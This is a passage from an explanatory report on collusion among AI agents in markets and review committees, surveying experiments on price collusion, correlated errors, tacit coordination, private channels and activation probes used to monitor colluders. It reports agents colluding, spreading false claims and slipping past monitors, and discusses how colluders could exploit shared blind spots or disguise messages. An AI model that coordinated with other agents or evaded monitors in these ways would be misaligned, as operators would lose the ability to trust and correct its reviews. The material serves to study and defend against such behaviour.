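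Profits differed widely between the single-model markets. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% the monopoly profit, Claude sellers reached 79%, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers gained nothing because they raised their prices above the monopoly level and lost too many customers.

As a group, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the single-model ones. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. For a group of four, this favours limiting each model family to one seat rather than two. But collusion in the single-model markets ranged from 0% to 79%, so an operator whose agents all use a model that rarely colludes could increase collusion by adding other models.

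The choice of models mattered more than mixing itself. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and mixed markets that included it were more collusive than markets made up of only one of the same models. Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down, so mixed markets with Claude were less collusive. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from settling in any market. An operator would therefore learn more by testing the proposed combination than by counting the model families in it.

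Lee describes a similar result by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who paired models in a market where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. Pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it in that study, so the instruction that worked on GPT-5-mini may not work elsewhere.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers who could exchange messages traded with five buyers. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The average price was $91.44 when all the sellers were GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $89.37 when three were GPT and two were Claude. The mixed groups made the highest total profit, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank the groups. These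 results suggest that adding a more accommodating model can lower prices, but they don't show that the mixture itself prevents collusion.

Different models may collude more easily on a committee than in a market. Sellers must agree on one of many possible prices, and each can profit by undercutting the rest. Committee members only choose between approving and rejecting, so different models could converge on approval without exchanging messages. A member may also gain nothing by rejecting a partner's faulty software. In Cahyono's verification game, collusion often re-formed even when an agent was replaced with one from another developer.

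### The effective number of votes

Different models can also make the same mistakes when none of them is colluding. The effective number of votes measures how much information a committee loses in this way. For a committee of k members, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two members' errors. To find φ, a researcher gives each member a 1 for every case it gets wrong and a 0 for every case it gets right, then correlates the records of each pair. If φ is 0, nine members are worth nine votes. If φ is 1, they all fail on the same cases and are worth one vote.

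The formula, which comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, compares the variance of two averages. If each error has variance σ², the average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. If every pair of k errors has correlation φ, their average has variance

(σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it for nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had also judged each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth

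9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

At this correlation, no number of members could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. Five members were already worth 1.96.

A majority vote of the nine models was right in 72.0% of cases, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. In the 319 cases where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

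Choosing models from different families helped very little. The average correlation was 0.389 between families and about 0.436 within them, so nine models from different families would be worth 2.2 independent votes and nine from one family 2.0. The within-family figure is weak evidence because it comes from only two pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. Each pair also consisted of different models, whereas nine identical copies that always gave the same answer would be worth one vote. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each family, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes, because the best models tended to fail on the same difficult cases.

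Some of the correlation may reflect questions with no clear answer. If people are divided, several models may choose the same defensible minority answer, and all count as wrong. But even on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes. In three other tests, including one where they chose the better of two responses, they were worth between 2.0 and 2.5. Groups of ten people were worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three sets of sentence questions. None of these tests involved reviewing software, where errors may be either more or less similar.

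Colluders on a committee of nine still need five seats for a majority, even if the effective number is 2.2, because the formula concerns information, not voting power. But shared mistakes can help them in another way. Suppose each of nine honest members misses a certain kind of bug 10% of the time. A majority misses the bug in 0.09% of cases if their misses are independent, but in 10% if they always miss the same ones. An author who knows which bugs the models miss could get faulty software approved without any allies on the committee.

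### One model in several roles

An operator with only one model can try to make its copies differ by giving them separate roles. *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) tested this with three copies of Qwen2.5-14B. One was prompted to solve problems methodically, one to verify sceptically and one to answer as a concise expert. Each copy wrote brief reasoning for 100 school mathematics questions.

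Another program converted each piece of reasoning into a list of 768 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in 768-dimensional space. The study measured representational similarity as the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.888. The study also calculated the effective rank, which estimates how many distinct directions a set of arrows covers. It was 2.17 out of a possible 3.

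The roles thus changed the wording more than the content. But the agents were all writing about the same question, which would make their texts similar however they reasoned. According to the study, its measure partly confuses this shared topic with shared reasoning. A different conversion program gave a similarity of 0.908. The effective rank is also not an effective number of votes, since it compares the agents' reasoning and not their mistakes.

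The researchers also tried giving more weight to agents whose reasoning differed from the rest. In one run, this version answered 87% of the questions correctly, compared with 84% for a simple majority among five answers from the same model. In a repeat of the test, both got 85%. The weighted version also let agents read parts of one another's reasoning, so neither run isolates the effect of the weights.

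A prompt can still weaken collusion if it changes an agent's goal. Keppo and colleagues did this with two copies of one model by telling one of them to care only about immediate profit. Telling an agent to be sceptical without changing its reward gives it no such reason to stop colluding.

### Combining the scores of similar judges

An operator that can't find more independent judges can look for a better way to combine the scores of the judges it has, though no weighting can add an opinion that none of them holds. Kohli tried several methods, including giving more weight to judges with a better record. Of the methods that worked consistently, the best closed at most 11% of the gap between the committee's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

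Acharya and colleagues had more success when the false scores were unrelated to the other judges' mistakes. They tested the geometric median on panels of three, using 13 models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. They replaced up to half of the judges' scores with false ones and compared the results with reference ratings.

In one test, each false score rated every quality of an answer at either the top or the bottom of the scale, chosen at random. When 30% of the scores were false, the geometric median of three judges' scores had a typical error of 1.18 points on a scale from 0 to 4, about 19% lower than the ordinary average's error of about 1.45. When no scores were false, the geometric median's error was usually about 1% higher than the average's, and at most 6.4% higher.

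In another test, the ordinary average had about 540 times the error of the geometric median. This is weak evidence about realistic attacks, because most of the false scores lay far outside the scale, and a simple check that rejects impossible scores would have removed nearly all of them. When the false scores were all zeros, or the reverse of the true ones, the two methods performed much more similarly.

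The judges' scores were also strongly correlated, at 0.49 on two sets of questions and 0.71 on the third. A related measure, which recorded whether each judge came close to the reference rating, gave correlations of 0.45 to 0.53. By that measure, three judges were worth about 1.5 votes. Acharya and colleagues adapted their guarantee to correlated judges, and it now holds with a probability of at least

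1 − 1/(β²n)

where n is the effective number of votes and β, the safety margin for unlucky panels, must be less than one half. For this probability to be above zero, n must be greater than four. At a correlation of 0.45, however, no panel can be worth more than 2.2 votes, so adding similar judges would never make the guarantee useful. The method may still work in practice, as it did in the tests.

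Colluders would be harder to resist than these false scores. Two random scores usually err in different directions and partly cancel out, but two colluders on a panel of three can submit the same score and make it the median. The median doesn't correct shared error either, because when all the honest judges rate an answer too highly, the median is too high as well.

### Telling shared error from collusion

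A committee's votes alone cannot show whether its members colluded or all missed the same bug. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on groups of similar AI agents, adds that shared failure can look like well-founded agreement. It recommends treating unanimity on unclear or unfamiliar cases as a possible warning sign, and including human reviewers and rule-based checks whose mistakes are likely to differ from the models'.

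An investigator who assumes that honest agents make independent mistakes will mistake their shared errors for collusion. In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong in 51 of the 1,000 cases, even though each judged the cases separately. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The right baseline is how often the same models fail together when they have no contact and no incentive to collude.

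Prices can also be misleading. The GPT sellers in Lee's experiment charged more than a monopolist would, which looks like collusion, but they made no extra profit by doing so. Keppo and colleagues say their experiments cannot identify the process that raised prices, and argue that high prices harm buyers whatever the cause. But the cause matters to an operator, because collusion and shared error call for different remedies.

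Agents' written reasons can suggest an explanation but not prove it. Keppo and colleagues found that their agents often mentioned avoiding price wars in their reasoning. Lee treats such statements only as description, since a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its decision.

The operator can get clearer evidence by showing the same software to fresh agents that use the same models but have no shared history, no contact with each other and no reward for approval. If they also miss the bug, shared error is enough to explain the original vote. If they find it, the operator should examine what the first group had learned, exchanged or stood to gain. This test could miss a hidden goal in the models' weights, because the fresh copies would have it too.

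The operator can also run a test that plants known bugs and changes only the author's name. A shared blind spot should affect everyone's software equally, whereas agents that trade favours should be more lenient towards their partners. Suppose a group approves 10% of faulty software from strangers and 40% from a suspected partner. With about 30 planted bugs under each name, the operator would detect the difference roughly four times out of five. The test fails if the agents recognise the planted bugs, or if they approve everyone's faulty work because they are rewarded for approving it.

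## Coordination between agents that do not share a committee

A random draw keeps most of the pool off any one committee, and rotation separates agents that have worked together. Both measures are less effective if separated agents can still follow a common plan. They may be able to because they think alike, start with the same instructions, or can exchange messages outside the committee. OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

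### Whether collusion among many systems is fragile

AI safety researchers disagree about whether a group of very capable AI systems would inevitably collude. Those who doubt it argue that collusion is fragile when it needs many different systems and a single refusal can stop it. They think it is even more fragile when the systems have little contact, each make one decision with no memory of earlier ones, and know little about one another's situation. Developers often have other reasons to build systems this way. For example, a varied set of critics catches more mistakes. These researchers claim only that some arrangements resist collusion, so one arrangement that fails does not refute them.

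Critics reply that systems much smarter than their designers, all of which would gain by cooperating, may find a way that the designers did not foresee. Each could estimate how likely the others are to cooperate, and join in if the probability is high enough. Suppose an agent gains g if it approves faulty software and the committee accepts it, loses L if it approves but the committee rejects it, and gets nothing by voting to reject. It does better by approving if the probability q that enough others approve satisfies

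q > L / (g + L)

which is 50% if L equals g.

The voting rule has a large effect on q. Suppose the agent believes that each of the other eight members has an independent 50% chance of approving. Under majority rule, it needs at least four of them to approve, and q is 64%, so it approves. If approval must be unanimous, q is 0.4%, so it rejects. Majority rule lacks one of the conditions that make collusion fragile, because colluders can succeed despite up to four refusals. Requiring unanimity would restore that condition, but it would also let a single colluder block any approval.

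Copies of one model are a harder case, because q is close to 1 under either rule if each copy expects the others to choose as it does. Defenders of the fragility argument accept that an operator must sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information, but say that limiting contact still helps when copies need new information to coordinate, such as which author to favour this week. An operator can also restart a copy from a saved state and vary what it sees, which makes deception riskier for the copy.

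### Matching choices without communication

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested how well more than 20 models find Schelling points. They used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The options for one question were Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. In one version of the task, participants simply picked an option. In another, they earned points only if an unseen partner chose the same option. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

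If m₁ of n answers choose the first option, m₂ the second and so on, the probability that two randomly chosen answers match is

the sum of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) over all options, divided by n(n − 1)

Aharon and colleagues multiply the rate at which two answers match by the number of options, so random choices score about 1. With five options, a score of 2.5 means that two answers match half the time, and perfect agreement scores 5. The table gives average scores for people and two model families.

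| Questions and task | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick any option | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, match a partner | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick any option | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, match a partner | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People's answers matched much more often when they had a reason to match, but the models' answers matched almost as often without one, so most of the models' agreement seems to come from similarity rather than strategy. Because the scores combine repeated answers from three Llama models or two Qwen models, they partly measure how often a model agrees with itself, which is what matters for a committee of copies.

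Aharon and colleagues also found that groups of models from one family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups, because their answers varied less. They give no overall figure for the gain. The result supports a diversity quota, at least against coordination of this kind.

The models often settled on choices that people would not. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to choose 2000, whereas models frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Models also tended to choose the first option listed, assuming another model would do the same. More reasoning did not improve coordination, and sometimes produced a long justification for choosing the first option anyway. An operator can remove position as a cue by shuffling the options separately for each committee member.

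Shared text can provide another cue. When the researchers told the models to choose as people from Nottingham would, the score on the question about times of the week reached 4.74, which means two answers matched about 95% of the time. Colluders might coordinate in a similar way by putting a phrase into a document that every committee member reads.

Colluders may also have to divide what they gain. In a second game, two players each decided, without communicating, who should get each of several discs. If they chose the same player, that player received the disc's value; otherwise both lost a fifth of it. Pairs of students earned a combined 51 points on average. When OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B was matched with the students' recorded choices, the pair earned about 61, so the model could share gains with a partner it had never met.

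These games show that models can coordinate, but not that they are willing to collude, because matching a partner broke no rule and harmed nobody. On a committee, the honest verdict may also be the most obvious choice, and similar models would then converge on it.

### Private channels between randomly chosen agents

In *Colosseum*, agents work together to divide software jobs among engineers, schedule hospital patients and supplies, or arrange meetings, and some of them can also talk privately. After a discussion, each agent chooses its own action, but all are supposed to maximise one joint reward. In the software task, this reward rises with the number and priority of the jobs they take on. It falls when the work costs more and when two agents take the same job.

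The study measures collusion in both the agents' actions and their messages. For actions, it uses regret, the extra reward an agent could have earned by changing only its own action. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of its members. If outsiders could each have earned three more points and members only one, the advantage is two. For messages, a language model scores them for collusion from 0 to 5.

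In the main test, the researchers picked two agents at random and gave them a private channel without suggesting what it was for. Across 19 models, the channel raised the collusion score for messages by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71) compared with runs that had no such channel. The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there was no clear effect on what the agents did. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce.

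Some of the increase in the message score may reflect ordinary teamwork. In one private message that the study presents as unprompted collusion, an agent claims a job that suits it and urges its partner not to duplicate work. An operator would normally welcome this. The test also can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

GPT-4.1 mini did gain from its private channel. The researchers ran it 50 times with and without the channel, and its coalition advantage was 2.18 higher with it (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They chose this model because it had already shown a large increase, so the result needs a fresh test.

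Agents colluded more clearly when told to maximise the coalition's own reward. The coalition's advantage then rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the message score rose by at least one point in 15. But some coalitions planned to collude and then chose actions that did not help them. In the hospital task, coalitions succeeded more reliably if they included the agent that controlled shared supplies. The random draw therefore needs to cover such roles as well as committee seats.

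Colluders who are not drawn for a committee may still influence the members who are. In the meeting task, several agents repeated the same false claim, for example that a colleague was away all week. The share of other agents who believed it grew roughly in proportion to the number repeating it. In a separate test, other agents accepted the claim in 8 of 40 cases, but in none of 40 when they could check a tamper-proof record of the colleague's availability.

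Monitoring a private channel also helped. Another language model read the channel and reported any agreement about dividing the jobs on the public message board. With GPT-5.4 mini agents instructed to collude, the coalition's advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 pairs of runs, though the size of the reduction is uncertain (interval 0.71 to 6.06). An operator can use this method only on channels it knows about, and colluders may disguise their messages.

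### What monitors of committees detect

Some monitors instead examine a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally while writing. They use a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers. In tests by Rose and colleagues, probes separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly. However, all the colluders and none of the honest agents had received an instruction to collude, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction.

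In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) studied committees of three to eight agents, all running Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The agents discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options, only one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 runs, some members had secret instructions to steer the committee towards the other option, and groups of two or more colluders also had a private channel. In another 300 runs, added to compare colluders with agents that refused, the selected members received the same instructions with a note saying that they had declined.

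Mohsin and Rahman report most results as an AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen colluder above a randomly chosen agent from the comparison group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A probe trained by the method of Rose and colleagues scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. A detector that looks for unusual activations flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

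The strongest probe, whose training data included refusers, separated them from colluders with a score of 1.00. Mohsin and Rahman then removed the instructions and private messages from the model's input but kept the agents' own public messages, and the score fell to 0.61. In similar tests with a code-review task and two other models, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of the drop may be because the probe was never trained on activations from such shortened text. Still, the probe seems to have succeeded mostly by detecting the instruction or the note of refusal, not the decision to collude.

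The timing of a test can also make a monitor look better than it is. A rule that only checked whether anyone had chosen the colluders' option scored 0.990 after the vote, but it had nothing to check before then. If the decision is hard to reverse, an operator needs a warning before the vote.

The public discussion gave little warning of collusion. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the colluding group's preferred option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a monitor that tracked which option each member publicly supported in each round. When set to flag 1% of runs without collusion, it caught 5% of attempts.

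One experiment tested whether activations contain the decision to collude itself by giving agents the same instructions and letting each one choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices still scored 0.73 at telling colluders from refusers after the instructions were removed. The best version of the probe caught 45% of attempts with a false alarm rate of about 1%. If an operator ran 1,000 committees and colluders made an attempt on 50 of them, that version would catch about 22 attempts and raise about ten false alarms.

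Another test trained the goal into the model's weights, with no instruction to collude. Agents trained on colluders' replies voted for the unsupported option 96% of the time, compared with 0% for agents trained on honest replies. The strongest probe separated the two groups with a score of 0.995, but at its original alarm setting it also flagged 21% of the honestly trained committees. It may also have been detecting traces of the training text rather than a goal.

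Monitors may do worse when nobody plans the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman applied their strongest probe to records from Shi and colleagues, in which agents that review one another's work collude without being told to. The probe scored 0.50, no better than guessing. A simple classifier that counted words scored 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion openly.

Replacing every agent that such a monitor flags could do harm. If colluders send their proposal to many agents, the monitor may flag those that refuse it almost as often as those that accept, so the operator would also remove agents whose refusals make collusion fragile. The operator would do better to respond to a flag by finding out where the proposal came from.

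### A random draw with memory or messaging left open

The capture formula already assumes that all colluders on a committee vote together. Letting the 20 colluders in the pool of 100 exchange messages therefore does not change their 1.5% chance of drawing five of nine seats. But it helps them reach and win over honest members after the draw.

Open messaging or a shared memory also weakens the protection that comes from any two agents rarely meeting. Suppose 20 of 100 agents collude, and a colluding author submits software to a committee of nine drawn at random from the other 99. A given partner sits on that committee 9% of the time, so the author waits 11 submissions on average for that partner to return a favour. But at least one of the other 19 colluders sits on 87% of such committees, and if the colluders keep a common record of favours, any of them can return the favour. A single ally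 can argue the author's case or pass on confidential information, although it cannot decide a majority vote.

Shared memory can also undo the effect of replacing agents. A fresh agent can learn from it which authors to favour, just as it can from notes left by departing agents, so replacement becomes closer to reshuffling.

An operator can limit these effects by giving each committee its own memory and blocking outside messages from the time its members are drawn until their votes are final. Members could still read the case file and a record of checked facts. However, a committee that discovers a security flaw can't then warn another committee reviewing similar software. The operator could check such warnings and pass them on.

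To test whether committees are kept separate, the operator can give one committee a harmless invented detail and see whether it appears in another committee's notes or messages. This test can reveal a leak, but it can't detect copies of the same agent that reach the same decision without communicating, so the operator still needs a quota on copies.
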